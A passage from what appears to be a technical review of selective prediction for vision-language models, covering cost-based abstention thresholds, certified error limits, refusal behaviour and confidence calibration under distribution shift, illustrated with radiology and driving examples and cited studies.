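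The test also needs a lot of data. With 100 thresholds and the slightly conservative formula the researchers used, a single model needs at least 168 accepted answers without an error to pass at 5%. If 500 questions remain after retraining, the most confident third must contain no errors. A hospital can reduce this number by choosing one threshold on older labelled films and certifying only that threshold on new ones. It would then need 59 accepted answers without an error, although the threshold would have to be strict enough to make such a run likely.

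## When a model should decline to answer

A certificate shows that a system stays within an error limit, but a hospital still has to set that limit based on how much harm an error does compared with a deferral. Selective prediction is the study of systems that can answer or decline. Such a system combines a model that produces an answer with a selection function that determines whether to release it.

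### The cost rule

Suppose a correct answer costs nothing, an error costs $C_e$ and a deferral costs $C_d$. If an answer has probability $p$ of being correct, accepting it has an expected cost of $(1-p)C_e$. The system should accept when this is less than the cost of deferring:

$$(1-p)C_e<C_d \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p>1-\frac{C_d}{C_e}.$$

If an error costs 20 times as much as a deferral, the system should answer only when its confidence is above $1-1/20=0.95$. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (Ortiz, 2026) credits this rule to C. K. Chow, who showed in a 1970 paper that a confidence threshold minimises total cost.

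If one error is as bad as 20 deferrals, Chow's rule is stricter than a 5% limit on the overall error rate. It applies to each answer separately, so safe answers can't make up for risky ones. Suppose 60 answers have a calibrated confidence of 0.99 and 40 have 0.90. Accepting all 100 gives an expected 4.6 errors, which is within the limit but as bad as 92 deferrals. Chow's rule defers the 40 less certain answers, which leaves 0.6 expected errors and a total loss equivalent to $0.6\times20+40=52$ deferrals.

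Whitehead and colleagues compare models using a points system that leads to the same rule. With a penalty of $c$ points for a wrong answer, the best threshold is $c/(c+1)$, or 0.95 when $c$ is 19. When they tuned thresholds for penalties of 1, 10 and 100, their best system answered 79%, 40% and 11% of questions, with error rates of 18%, 5.4% and 0.6%.

### When the premises fail

Chow's rule assumes that confidence is calibrated. An overconfident score makes the system accept answers it should send for review, as score B did before Platt scaling. An underconfident score wastes reviews. If answers with a score of 0.90 are right 99% of the time, the system uses a full review to avoid an expected loss of 0.2 reviews. A threshold fitted to labelled cases avoids both mistakes, but it may no longer minimize the expected loss when the patients or the scanner change.

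The rule also assumes that we know how bad each type of error is relative to a review. Suppose a missed pneumothorax is 100 times as bad as a review and a false alarm is 5 times as bad. The system should then accept a "No" only when its probability is above 0.99 and a "Yes" only above 0.80. With a single threshold of 0.95, it would accept a "No" at 0.96, for an expected loss of 4 reviews, and defer a "Yes" at 0.90, although accepting it would have an expected loss of only 0.5 reviews.

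The harm from a deferral also varies. If only one radiologist is on duty at night and each review delays other urgent patients, a deferral might do four times as much harm as it does by day. An error is then as harmful as 5 deferrals instead of 20, so the threshold falls to 0.80.

The radiologist may also misread a share $h$ of the deferred films. The expected loss from a deferral is then $C_d+hC_e$, and the threshold becomes $1-C_d/C_e-h$. With $C_e/C_d=20$ and a 4% error rate, the threshold is 0.91.

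### Four ways to decline

| Method | What it requires | How to make it more cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold on confidence | A confidence score | Raise the threshold |
| Trained selector | Labelled answers, usually the model's internal states | Raise the selector's threshold |
| "I don't know" or "none of the above" option | A change to the prompt | Reword the prompt |
| Training the model to refuse | Training examples and access to the weights | Train again |

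A threshold is the simplest of these to adjust and audit, but how well it works depends on the score. Whitehead and colleagues tested four older models, using each model's own top probability as the score. At a 1% error limit, the models could answer only 5.8% to 7.5% of questions. CLIP-ViL, the most accurate of the four, answered fewer than ViLBERT.

A threshold can also control workload instead of errors. *CLOSE* (2026) sets thresholds without labels to refuse a chosen share of claims about objects in an image. With Qwen3-VL-8B and a target of 20%, the actual share was 21.5% on one dataset and 20.3% on another. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, the share in one test met the same target on average but ranged from 15.5% to 23.3% across quarters of the data. Such a threshold can keep the number of reviews near what the staff can handle, but it does not limit how many accepted claims are wrong.

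Whitehead and colleagues added a selector, a small network that predicts whether an answer is correct, and trained it on about 86,000 questions. It raised the share of questions answered at a 1% error limit to between 8.3% and 15.7%. The selector needed information from both the image and the question. In a test on CLIP-ViL, the full selector accepted 12.9% of answers at that limit, compared with 0.02% for a selector that used only the question and none for one that used only the image. Training the selector to predict partial credit also worked better than training it to label answers right or wrong, which gave 6.5%.

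Any commercial model can be given an explicit option to decline, but it may not use that option. Ortiz told Gemini 2.0 Flash to decline questions about a video if the visual evidence was insufficient. Gemini returned a readable reply to 297 of 300 questions and left the answer blank at most once, although 23.6% of its answers were wrong.

Training can make refusals more common. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) measured how often models answered when the image was invalid, before and after training.

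| Invalid image | Aya-Vision-8B, before and after | Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | 81.8%, 0% | 86.1%, 0.4% |
| From the same domain | 61.0%, 43.8% | 63.3%, 30.6% |
| From another domain | 61.6%, 10.4% | 62.4%, 5.7% |

Training nearly eliminated answers about blank images, but the models still answered many questions when the invalid image came from the same domain. This may be more dangerous in a hospital, where a mix-up is more likely to involve another patient's film than a blank one. The refusal rate on invalid images also has to be read alongside the rate on valid ones, because a model that refuses everything would score perfectly on invalid images.

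### Unknown answers and missing evidence

A model may need to decline because it has not learned the answer or because the image lacks the information needed to answer, and these cases call for different fallbacks. Neither a low confidence score nor a selector trained only to predict errors distinguishes them. Whitehead and colleagues designed their selector to detect the model's own uncertainty, but some of the questions it declined were ambiguous or unanswerable for anyone.

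Without the image, no amount of medical knowledge can reveal the answer, so removing it isolates the problem of missing evidence. Nam, Fensore and colleagues (2026) did this with four open models in *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models*. They asked the models for breast density, which has four categories, and for the BI-RADS category, a standard code that guides follow-up after a mammogram. Every question included a "None of the above" option. The models received the real mammogram, an unrelated photograph, a blank grey image or no image. The table shows how often they chose "None of the above".

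| Model | BI-RADS, real | BI-RADS, no valid image | Density, real | Density, no valid image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 12.7% |
| Lingshu-7B | 0% | 20.6% | 0% | 20.9% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 62.8% | 91.7% | 33.2% | 81.5% |
| InternVL3-8B | 13.7% | 91.0% | 0% | 75.3% |

The two medical models rarely declined to answer when they weren't given a valid mammogram. On the BI-RADS questions, Lingshu declined only when given the unrelated photograph. MedGemma chose a BI-RADS category every time, with an average stated confidence of about 95 out of 100.

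The wording of the option may explain part of this. "None of the above" means no listed category is correct, which is different from "I cannot tell". BI-RADS has a category 0 for incomplete assessments that need more imaging, so a model could defensibly choose it for a blank image. That answer would still count as a failure to decline in the study. But density has no such category, and MedGemma still gave a density for 87% of the invalid images.

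Qwen declined most of the invalid images, but on the BI-RADS questions it also declined 62.8% of the real mammograms. Its overall accuracy was 2.9%, so it was right on only about 8% of the real mammograms for which it chose a category. On a second dataset, where a question could include several images from one exam, it declined only 0.7% of the real cases.

A hospital that relies on an explicit option to decline has to test that option on its own images, both valid and invalid. It could also offer separate options for "the image does not show this" and "I cannot interpret this image", then check whether the model uses each one correctly.

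### Thresholds when a video loses frames

Ortiz ran two tests of confidence thresholds on 300 multiple-choice questions about videos. In the first, Gemini 2.0 Flash received up to 18 frames from each video and output a confidence between 0 and 1.

| Threshold | Share accepted | Errors among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 23.6% |
| 0.54 | 97.3% | 22.6% |
| 0.71 | 63.7% | 9.4% |
| 0.83 | 63.0% | 9.0% |
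| 0.92 | 17.3% | 1.9% |

Higher thresholds reduced errors. But the model's stated confidence took only a few values, so the share of answers accepted fell in large steps, and a hospital could not choose a point between them. Of these thresholds, only 0.92 met a 5% error limit, with one error in 52 accepted answers (1.9%). Certifying that limit with one error requires at least 93 accepted answers.

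The second test cut each video to 6 frames. Without a threshold, the error rate rose from 23.6% to 27.4%. Mean confidence fell only from 0.832 to 0.804, and the median stayed at 0.9. Ortiz concludes that the model does not detect when its evidence is insufficient, because confidence fell by 3% while the number of frames fell by 67%.

Frame count is a poor measure here, since many of the questions can be answered from a single frame. Accuracy fell by 3.8 percentage points and mean confidence by 2.8, so confidence followed accuracy fairly closely. The threshold of 0.71 also kept the error rate among accepted answers at about 9%, as the share accepted fell from 63.7% to 53.7%.

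Another of Ortiz's experiments supports the conclusion better. It used token probabilities and took all 6 frames from one half of the video, so the model could not see events in the other half. Accuracy fell from 82.4% to 77.3% with the first half and 78.7% with the second, while the mean top probability barely changed, from 0.871 to 0.861 and 0.872 respectively. With 300 questions, the estimates of these drops are imprecise, but the results show that confidence can stay high when the missing evidence matters.

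### Offering several answers or looking again

Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Conformal Abstention Policies for Adaptive Risk Management*, let a system return a prediction set as an alternative to giving one answer or declining. Their method computes an uncertainty score, 1 minus the top probability, and compares it with two thresholds. Suppose the thresholds are 0.40 and 0.65, and three films have top probabilities of 0.96, 0.50 and 0.30. The scores are 0.04, 0.50 and 0.70, so the system would normally give one answer for the first film, a set for the second and no answer for the third. The choice is random, with probabilities that change gradually around the thresholds, so the same film could get a different response on another run.

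Conformal calibration sets both thresholds, using miss rates chosen by reinforcement learning. The reward favours accuracy and penalises large prediction sets and abstentions. With LLaVA-v1.6-34B on five datasets of general image questions, the average AUROC was 0.80, compared with 0.74 for the simple conformal score $1-f(x)_y$ and 0.71 for Adaptive Prediction Sets. ECE was 0.029, compared with 0.111 and 0.167 respectively.

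These gains may be overstated, because the training procedure, as described, computes its reward on the test set. The reported 90% coverage also counts some abstentions as successes, so it is not the usual probability that a prediction set contains the correct answer. Tayebati and colleagues warn that a learned policy may overfit or distort the conformal guarantee. A hospital would have to freeze the learned policy, then certify it on new labelled cases.

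Looking for more evidence in the image can turn some deferrals into answers. ReCoVERR, the 2024 method of Srinivasan and colleagues, does this by asking follow-up questions:

1. If the model's confidence is below the threshold, the software rewrites its answer as a statement to check.
2. A language model writes related questions, up to ten in each of ten rounds, and the multimodal model answers them using the same image.
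3. The software keeps answers that have high confidence and that affect whether the statement is likely to be true.
4. If the collected answers imply the statement with a probability of at least 0.9, the system releases the original answer. Otherwise it declines.

In one example, the model answered with 0.53 confidence that a bus had the colours of the British flag. When asked for the colour of the bus, it answered "yellow and blue" with 0.93 confidence, so the system correctly declined to answer the original question. At a 20% error limit, ReCoVERR raised the share of questions that LLaVA-1.5 answered from 59.3% to 72.7%, and the error rate rose from 16.5% to 19.5%.

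At a 10% error limit, the share of questions answered rose from 25.1% to 45.4%, but the error rate reached 11.3%. BLIP2, which was overconfident, went from 6.1% to 14.3%. The method depends on calibrated confidence in the follow-up answers. When the researchers accepted follow-up answers with a confidence of only 0.5, a calibrated version of BLIP2 had a 28.4% error rate at a 20% limit.

*Look Again Before You Abstain* combines a second look at the image with a certified limit. Its score measures how much more probable a claim becomes when the model receives the actual image instead of a black one. If the score is borderline, the software zooms in on five parts of the image and keeps the highest score.

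Keeping the original threshold after this step is unsafe because taking the highest of several scores can also raise the scores of false claims. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and a false claim scores 0.3 on the whole image. If one of the five crops scores 0.6, the system accepts the claim. In the experiments, keeping the original threshold exceeded the error limit in all 300 random splits of the data. The remedy is to run the entire procedure on the calibration cases and set a new threshold using the resulting scores.

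The table shows the certified share of claims that LLaVA-1.5 could assert about whether an object was present.

| Error limit | Without a second look | With a second look |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 6% |
| 10% | 23% | 32% |
| 20% | 28% | 42% |

At a 5% limit, the second look made things worse because the researchers tested seven rules for when to zoom as well as 17 thresholds, and so many tests require a large correction. With the same correction, the system without a second look would have certified only 4%.

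The paper reports that over 80% of claims were withheld at a 5% error limit, but this figure comes from a related test without a certificate's safety margin. Half of the claims in that test were false by design, so only 53% of the claims could have been asserted even with a perfect ranking. Among claims from captions that LLaVA wrote, 20.6% were false. A second look raised the certified share of these claims from 24% to 34% at a 10% limit, but at a 5% limit the share was zero with or without it.

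### Does abstention make the system useless?

These figures support the objection that a safe system may decline too often to be worth having. The acceptance rate can also overstate the benefit. Suppose a system accepts 200 easy films out of 1,000, and a radiologist needs one minute to read each of these but four minutes for each of the other 800. Accepting 20% of the films then saves only 200 of 3,400 minutes, or about 6% of the reading time. Whitehead and colleagues found that their selector accepted some harder questions that the simple threshold declined, so a better score can help a system accept harder cases as well as more cases.

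Answering few questions can still be better than answering all of them. With a penalty of 100 points for a wrong answer, CLIP-ViL earned 8 points per 100 questions with the selector and lost 2,163 when it answered every question. Perfect selection would have earned 70. The same system could answer 38% of questions at a 5% error limit and 83% at a 20% limit. If a hospital needs a limit so strict that the model can answer almost nothing, that is a reason to use the model for another task or not at all, since lowering the threshold would only hide the problem.

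### Does it shift errors to particular groups?

A single threshold can also help most patients while making the accepted answers less reliable for a smaller group. Suppose the model is wrong about 10% of 900 patients in group A and 20% of 100 patients in group B.

| Group | Errors before abstention | Accepted | Errors among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 of 900 (10%) | 600 | 12 (2%) |
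| B | 20 of 100 (20%) | 40 | 12 (30%) |
| Both | 110 of 1,000 (11%) | 640 | 24 (3.8%) |

The overall error rate meets a 5% limit, but a patient in group B whose answer the system accepts is worse off than before. This happens when confidence ranks answers badly within the group, for example because the model gives high confidence to wrong answers on images from an older scanner used mainly for those patients. The system also defers more of group B's cases, 60% compared with 33%, so these patients wait longer if reviews are slow.

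The experiments described here report results for whole datasets, so they don't show how common this is. Abstention can also reduce unequal errors. Whitehead and colleagues cite earlier work on image captions in which a model that is unsure of a person's gender uses a neutral word instead of guessing. They suggest that the penalty for a wrong answer could vary by type of error, which would let a developer make the system more cautious where mistakes do more harm.

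A hospital can check for the problem by measuring acceptance and error rates in each group. Where a group's errors are too frequent, it can raise the threshold or defer every case. Finding enough labelled cases is difficult, because the 59 error-free answers needed to certify a 5% limit must all come from group B. If one patient in ten belongs to that group and the system accepts 40% of the group's cases, the hospital would need cases from about 1,480 patients.

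## Confidence under distribution shift

The thresholds and certificates described so far come from labelled cases, and they apply to new cases only if both come from the same population. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a hospital or carmaker used to validate a system and the data the system meets in use. If $x$ stands for the input and $y$ for the correct answer, three things can change:

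| What changes | What stays the same | Medical example | Driving example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The inputs, $P(x)$ | The correct answer for a given input | The hospital buys a new X-ray machine | The first snow of winter falls |
| The case mix, $P(y)$ | How each condition or situation looks | A tool validated on emergency patients moves to a screening clinic | A car leaves the city for a motorway, where pedestrians are rare |
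| The relation, $P(y\mid x)$ | Possibly everything the camera records | A new guideline changes which collapsed lungs need urgent treatment | The car enters a country that forbids turning right on red |

The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* calls a change in the inputs "covariate shift" and a change in the case mix "label shift". Real changes often combine several kinds of shift. *MVC-Bench* (2026), a test of calibration in medical models, gives examples from three specialties. Eye clinics use different cameras, laboratories stain tissue differently, and hospitals that take chest X-rays serve populations that differ in age and rates of disease.

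### The same model in two clinics

A change in case mix can make a model's "Yes" unreliable even if the model reads every film as well as before. Suppose it detects 90% of pneumothoraces and correctly clears 90% of healthy patients. If a share $\pi$ of patients have a pneumothorax, the error rate among "Yes" answers is

$$P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{Yes})=\frac{0.1(1-\pi)}{0.9\pi+0.1(1-\pi)}.$$

When half the patients have a pneumothorax, 10% of the model's "Yes" answers are wrong. In a clinic where only 5% have one, that is 50 of every 1,000 patients. The model answers "Yes" for 45 of these 50 and for 95 of the 950 without a pneumothorax, so 95 of its 140 "Yes" answers, or 68%, are wrong.

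| Patients with a pneumothorax | Wrong "Yes" answers | Wrong "No" answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 10% | 90% |
| 5% | 68% | 0.6% | 90% |

If the model gives every answer a confidence of 0.90, its expected calibration error is zero in both clinics, because its overall accuracy is 90% in both. A hospital that monitored only accuracy and calibration error would see no change.

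Bayes' rule gives a correction if pneumothoraces and healthy lungs look the same in both places. The software multiplies the odds of "Yes" by the ratio of the new odds of disease to the old ones. If prevalence falls from 50% to 5%, that ratio is (0.05/0.95)/(0.5/0.5), or 0.053. A "Yes" with a probability of 0.90 has odds of 9, which the correction lowers to 0.47, a probability of 0.32. The same calculation raises the confidence in a "No" from 0.90 to 0.994.

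The hospital has to correct "Yes" and "No" answers separately. Platt scaling on the confidence score cannot do this, because it turns every 0.90 into the same number.

### Brain scans from patients and healthy volunteers

In *Answer or Defer?*, Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) tested the stated confidence of eight open models on 3,888 brain MRI slices from two populations. Of these, 1,206 came from 150 people treated for glioma, a type of brain tumour, and 2,682 from 100 healthy volunteers. About 70% of the patients' slices contained an annotated abnormality, and the researchers counted all the volunteers' slices as normal. The models stated whether each slice showed a tumour or gross abnormality and gave a confidence from 0 to 100.

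No threshold kept any model's error rate among accepted answers within 5% on the patients' slices. The search covered every threshold and used the correct answers, which favours the models, so its failure is strong negative evidence. At a 10% limit, Gemma-4-12B could accept 24.4% of the slices and every other model at most 2.5%.

The table shows the results at a 20% limit and, for comparison, the results of a rule that ignores confidence. This rule accepts every "Yes", every "No" or every answer, whichever gives the highest acceptance rate within the limit.

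| Model | Abnormal slices detected | Volunteers' slices called normal | Accepted using confidence | Accepted using the answer alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 42.3% | 95.7% | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 19.8% | 70.7% | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4.2% | 83.7% | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 61.9% | 27.4% | 0 | 0 |
| MedGemma-4B | 42.4% | 72.7% | 0 | 35.2% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 61.6% | 52.5% | 48.3% | 51.9% |
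| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 63.7% | 62.6% | 2.5% | 0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 69.0% | 69.0% | 57.8% | 0 |

A hospital using MedGemma or Gemma-4-12B would do better to ignore the stated confidence and accept every "Yes". For Qwen3.6-27B, 20.2% of "Yes" answers were wrong, so accepting them all exceeded the error limit by a fraction of a point. This small excess makes the benefit of using confidence appear large.

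Results on the volunteers make some models look better than they are. None of the volunteers had a tumour, so a model's error rate on them was its share of "Yes" answers. InternVL2.5-8B met the 5% limit on the volunteers without deferring anything, but it missed more than half of the abnormal slices from patients. Qwen2.5-VL-7B met the 20% limit but missed 96% of those slices.

### Why the correlation reversed

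For all eight models, the correlation between confidence and correctness had opposite signs in the two populations. For Gemma-4-12B, it was positive on the patients but −0.82 on the volunteers, so its wrong answers on the volunteers tended to have higher confidence than its right ones. The correlations for MedGemma and Qwen2.5-VL-7B were close to zero on the patients, and the study gives no margins of error for them, so those two reversals could be due to chance.

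Sabbaghziarani and colleagues explain the reversal by splitting the covariance between confidence $c$ and correctness $z$, where $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Cov}(c,z)=q(1-q)(\mu_1-\mu_0)(\text{PPV}-\text{NPV})+q\,\text{Cov}(c,z\mid\text{Yes})+(1-q)\,\text{Cov}(c,z\mid\text{No}).$$

Here $q$ is the share of "Yes" answers, and $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the mean confidences of "Yes" and "No" answers. PPV is the share of "Yes" answers that are right, and NPV is the same share for "No" answers. The product that contains PPV and NPV is positive when the answer the model gives more confidently is also more often right in that population. The last two terms measure whether confidence separates right from wrong within the "Yes" answers and within the "No" answers.

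Gemma-4-12B averaged a confidence of about 0.97 when it answered "Yes" and 0.905 when it answered "No", whether it was right or wrong. The last two terms are therefore close to zero. Among the patients, 52% of its answers were "Yes", with a PPV of 0.83 and an NPV of about 0.44, so the covariance is roughly

$$0.52\times0.48\times0.065\times(0.83-0.44)\approx+0.006.$$

Among the volunteers, every "Yes" was wrong and every "No" was right, which makes PPV 0 and NPV 1:

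$$0.475\times0.525\times0.065\times(0-1)\approx-0.016.$$

The model was more confident in "Yes" in both populations, but the correlation changed sign because the population changed. The combined correlation of −0.46 does not describe either population.

This explanation is approximate, because the average confidences combine patients and volunteers, and the researchers had them for only four of the models. The calculation fits three of these, but InternVL2.5-8B had a small difference within each answer that had the opposite effect. Even when the averages are equal, there can also be a useful group of very confident answers. About 17% of Gemma-4-12B's "Yes" answers on the patients were wrong, yet a threshold could select a group with at most 10% errors, so its confidence contained some information about individual slices.

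### How much the brain study can support

The comparison does not isolate case mix, because the patients' and volunteers' images came from different scanners and only the patients' images had the skull digitally removed. To address this, Sabbaghziarani and colleagues reweighted the patients' slices to represent other case mixes. When 70% of slices were abnormal, 17% of Gemma-4-12B's "Yes" answers were wrong, compared with 81% when 10% were abnormal. The calculation holds detection rates fixed, as with the two clinics. The researchers did not test what happens when a hospital applies a threshold chosen for one case mix to another.

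The labels are a bigger weakness. Annotators had outlined abnormalities using several types of MRI scan, and a slice counted as abnormal if the outlines covered at least 25 mm² of it. The model received only one type of scan, where the abnormality might be invisible. The outlines also included surgical cavities and changes that radiation can cause, so the labels do not match the question exactly. No radiologist read the individual slices. Label errors affect the results at the 5% limit most.

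As a partial check, the researchers kept only abnormal slices with an outlined area of at least 400 mm² and normal slices at least 10 mm from any outline. None of the four models met the 5% limit on this subset either. But GLM-4.6V-Flash's acceptance rate at a 20% limit rose from 2.5% to 56%, so the results at looser limits depend heavily on which slices the test includes.

The study also suggests that if a hospital began scanning patients earlier in their disease, when tumours are smaller, the models could miss more of them with almost no drop in average confidence. The models detected only 3% to 46% of the smallest abnormalities, those between 0.25 and 1 cm². Qwen3.6-27B's detection rate nearly doubled from the smallest to the largest abnormalities, while its mean confidence rose only from 0.95 to 0.96.

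### Noisy, blurred and dark images

In *Know What You do not Know*, Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025) tested whether models' stated confidence fell along with their accuracy on damaged images. They applied electronic noise, blur and JPEG compression, three types of damage taken from a benchmark for self-driving cars, each at five levels of severity. They put 78 questions about everyday photographs to GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus, commercial models from 2023 and 2024.

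As the photographs were damaged more heavily, the models' accuracy fell faster than their confidence. GPT-4V was asked what was on a sheep and correctly answered "Tag on ear" with 95% confidence. After the researchers added a little noise to the photograph, it answered that there was nothing unusual, again with 95% confidence. On 29 difficult questions, calibration error rose with every kind of damage for all three models. On 36 easier questions, the rise was small with blur and compression, and largest for Claude and Gemini with noise. The other 13 questions asked for counts with a 95% confidence interval. These intervals usually contained the true number less than 25% of the time, even on undamaged photographs.

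The models sometimes declined to answer when images were severely damaged, and the accuracy and calibration figures exclude these cases. GPT-4V declined difficult questions most often and had the lowest calibration error. A deployed system could treat these refusals as deferrals, but the models refused less reliably when the damage was noise, which some mistook for the dots of a pointillist painting.

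Token probabilities can respond better to damaged images. Ferdous (2026) found this in *Bigger or Cheaper?*, which tested three versions of Qwen2-VL. One had 2 billion parameters stored at 16 bits each, and the others had 2 billion and 7 billion parameters quantized (compressed) to 4 bits each to save memory. Each model chose the correct dish from four options for 100 food photographs, each shown undamaged and in 18 damaged versions, including motion blur, glare and low light.

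| Model | Accuracy | AUROC of stated confidence | AUROC of mean token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion, 16-bit | 90.4% | 0.56 | 0.95 |
| 2 billion, 4-bit | 88.8% | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| 7 billion, 4-bit | 93.5% | 0.69 | 0.98 |

Compressing the smaller model reduced its accuracy by 1.6 percentage points but lowered the AUROC of its token probabilities from 0.95 to 0.80. A carmaker that validates a model and then compresses it to fit a car's computer would therefore need to validate the model's confidence again, even if accuracy has barely changed.

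Ferdous also set a threshold on token probability that accepted 90% of the undamaged photographs, then kept it for the damaged ones.

| Model | Photographs | Accepted | Errors among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion, 4-bit | Undamaged | 90% | 2% |
| | Severe low light | 48% | 12% |
| | Severe glare | 65% | 18% |
| 7 billion, 4-bit | Undamaged | 90% | 0 |
| | Severe low light | 39% | 0 |
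| | Severe glare | 44% | 0 |

The larger model deferred more often when the images were damaged, as a safe system should. Its 39 accepted answers contained no errors, but a true error rate of about 7% could also produce that result. The deferral threshold also came from clean copies of the same photographs, so the test does not show how it would work on new ones. Ferdous does not consider the larger model safe in severe low light, where its accuracy fell to 80%, and recommends checking image quality before the model answers.

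### One old X-ray and one apple

Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*, describe a radiology model from Harrison.ai. Its confidence score depends on how widely the model spreads its attention, how much that attention differs between parts of the network, and how steady the model's internal state is from layer to layer. To illustrate the score on an unusual input, they gave the model an X-ray of a hand that Wilhelm Röntgen made in the 1890s, with a question outside its usual work. The score was 0.76, compared with about 0.80 on two modern clinical cases, and they say a trustworthy estimate should behave this way.

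One image is far too little evidence to draw a conclusion from the drop in the score. One of the clinical cases scored 0.79 after a correction for known distortions, so the gap between that case and this image may be only 0.03. The image's age, its poor quality and the odd question could each explain the drop. The model also answered correctly, so the example does not show that the score can be used to detect errors.

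In a counterexample from the same report, the model identified an apple in an artificial chest X-ray as a breast implant and kept that answer with high confidence when challenged. Mall and colleagues acknowledge that the score is uncalibrated and that their results are early and qualitative. Measuring how well the score detects errors would take many familiar and unfamiliar images with known answers.

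### What the remedies require

Several methods can adjust confidence or prediction sets after a shift. Each needs different information about the new setting.

| Remedy | What the hospital must know | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting for new inputs | How much more or less common each kind of input has become | The correct answer for a given input has not changed |
| Weighting for a new case mix | The new share of each condition | Each condition looks the same as before |
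| Adaptive conformal inference | The correct answer soon after each case | The hospital can tolerate errors while the method adjusts |
| Local recalibration | Correct answers for a sample of new cases | The new setting stays stable after the sample |

### Weighting the calibration cases

Suppose a hospital has 200 calibration films, 160 of standing patients and 40 taken at the bedside. The model's prediction sets contain the correct answer for 95% of the standing films and 70% of the bedside ones, so overall coverage is $0.8\times0.95+0.2\times0.70=0.90$. On a ward where half the films come from the bedside, overall coverage falls to 82.5%, even if coverage for each kind of film stays the same.

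Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, correct this by giving each calibration case a weight $w(x)$, its frequency in the new population divided by its frequency in the old one. A standing film gets $0.5/0.8=0.625$ and a bedside film gets $0.5/0.2=2.5$. Each film's share of the total weight is

$$p_i=\frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}w(x_j)+w(x)},$$

where $w(x)$ is the weight of the new film. The software chooses the threshold so that calibration films with scores at or below it hold at least 90% of the total weight. The prediction sets get larger, and coverage returns to at least 90%.

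Weighting makes the calibration set less informative, because a few cases now count for a lot. A common estimate of its effective size is

$$\hat n=\frac{\left(\sum_i w(x_i)\right)^2}{\sum_i w(x_i)^2},$$

which is 128 for these 200 films. If the new film is of a kind that was very rare in the calibration data, its own share can exceed 10%. The calibration films then cannot hold 90% of the weight, so the software has to include every possible answer. This is safe, but the film goes to a radiologist. If the old population contained no such films at all, the weight is undefined and the guarantee does not apply.

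Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighted conformal prediction on 1,503 noise measurements from aircraft wing sections, using 5,000 random splits. With a 90% target, ordinary conformal prediction covered 90.2% of cases without a shift and 82.2% with one. Weighting raised coverage under the shift to 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with weights estimated by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If the classifier gives an input a probability $p$ of being new, the input's weight is $p/(1-p)$. Estimating the weights this way requires new inputs but not their correct answers.

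Those measurements had only five variables, and estimating such ratios for images is much harder. A classifier that can perfectly distinguish two scanners would give infinite weights. Tibshirani and colleagues suggest a simpler approach when one known variable explains the shift. For example, if two hospitals have different proportions of men and women, but films within each sex have the same distribution at both, the weights can be calculated from those proportions alone.

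*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that when the case mix changes, the weights on calibration cases depend on the correct answer instead of the image. If the share of patients with a pneumothorax falls from 50% to 5%, each calibration case with a pneumothorax gets a weight of 0.1 and each case without one gets 1.9.

A hospital that does not know the new share can estimate it from the model's answers. If a fraction $q$ of the answers are "Yes", then

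$$\pi=\frac{q-(1-\text{specificity})}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}.$$

If a model has 90% sensitivity and specificity and answers "Yes" for 14% of patients, the estimated share of patients who are ill is 5%. This estimate works badly for a weak model because its denominator is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. On the glioma patients, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had a sensitivity of 4.2% and a specificity of 98.4%, which makes the denominator 0.026. An error of one percentage point in the share of "Yes" answers would then change the estimate by 38 points.

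Weighting restores only coverage, so a hospital that decides whether to accept or defer each answer still has to certify its threshold on cases from the new population.

### Adjusting after each answer

Adaptive conformal inference needs no estimate of how the population changed. Wang, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, credit it to a 2021 paper by Gibbs and Candès. The method makes the prediction sets more cautious after every miss and slightly less cautious after every success. If $\alpha$ is the target miss rate, $\alpha_t$ the working rate for case $t$, and $e_t$ is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, then

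$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-e_t).$$

With a 10% target and a step size $\gamma$ of 0.01, a miss lowers the working rate from 0.100 to 0.091 and a success raises it to 0.101. These changes balance when one set in ten misses the correct answer. Adding them up over $T$ cases gives the average miss rate:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}e_t=\alpha+\frac{\alpha_1-\alpha_{T+1}}{\gamma T}.$$

The working rate cannot move far below 0 or above 1, because the sets include every option when it falls below 0 and none when it rises above 1. The average therefore approaches the target under any shift, including a change in which answers are correct. But convergence can be slow. In this example, the equation guarantees an average within about 9 percentage points of the target after 1,000 cases and within 1 point after 10,000.

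The method also needs the correct answer to each case. That answer is available within seconds when a car predicts whether a pedestrian will step into the road, but a hospital that accepts a "No" may never check it. The guarantee concerns the long-run average, so overly cautious sets later can offset many misses just after a shift, which doesn't help the patients whose cases arrived during the shift.

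### Scores and calibration data for unfamiliar domains

Some researchers try to make the confidence score itself less sensitive to shift. Wang and colleagues' score combines how much the question reduces the model's uncertainty about an answer at each layer with how often that answer appears among repeated samples. They tested it on text-only models answering multiple-choice questions, calibrating on one academic subject and evaluating on another.

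Averaged over five models, the miss rate was 11.9%, down from 14.4% with an earlier method, and the average set shrank from 2.2 to 1.8 answers. Wang and colleagues do not claim that this restores the guarantee. They also cite methods that give more weight to calibration questions resembling the new one, but warn that the model may not be equally reliable on similarly worded questions.

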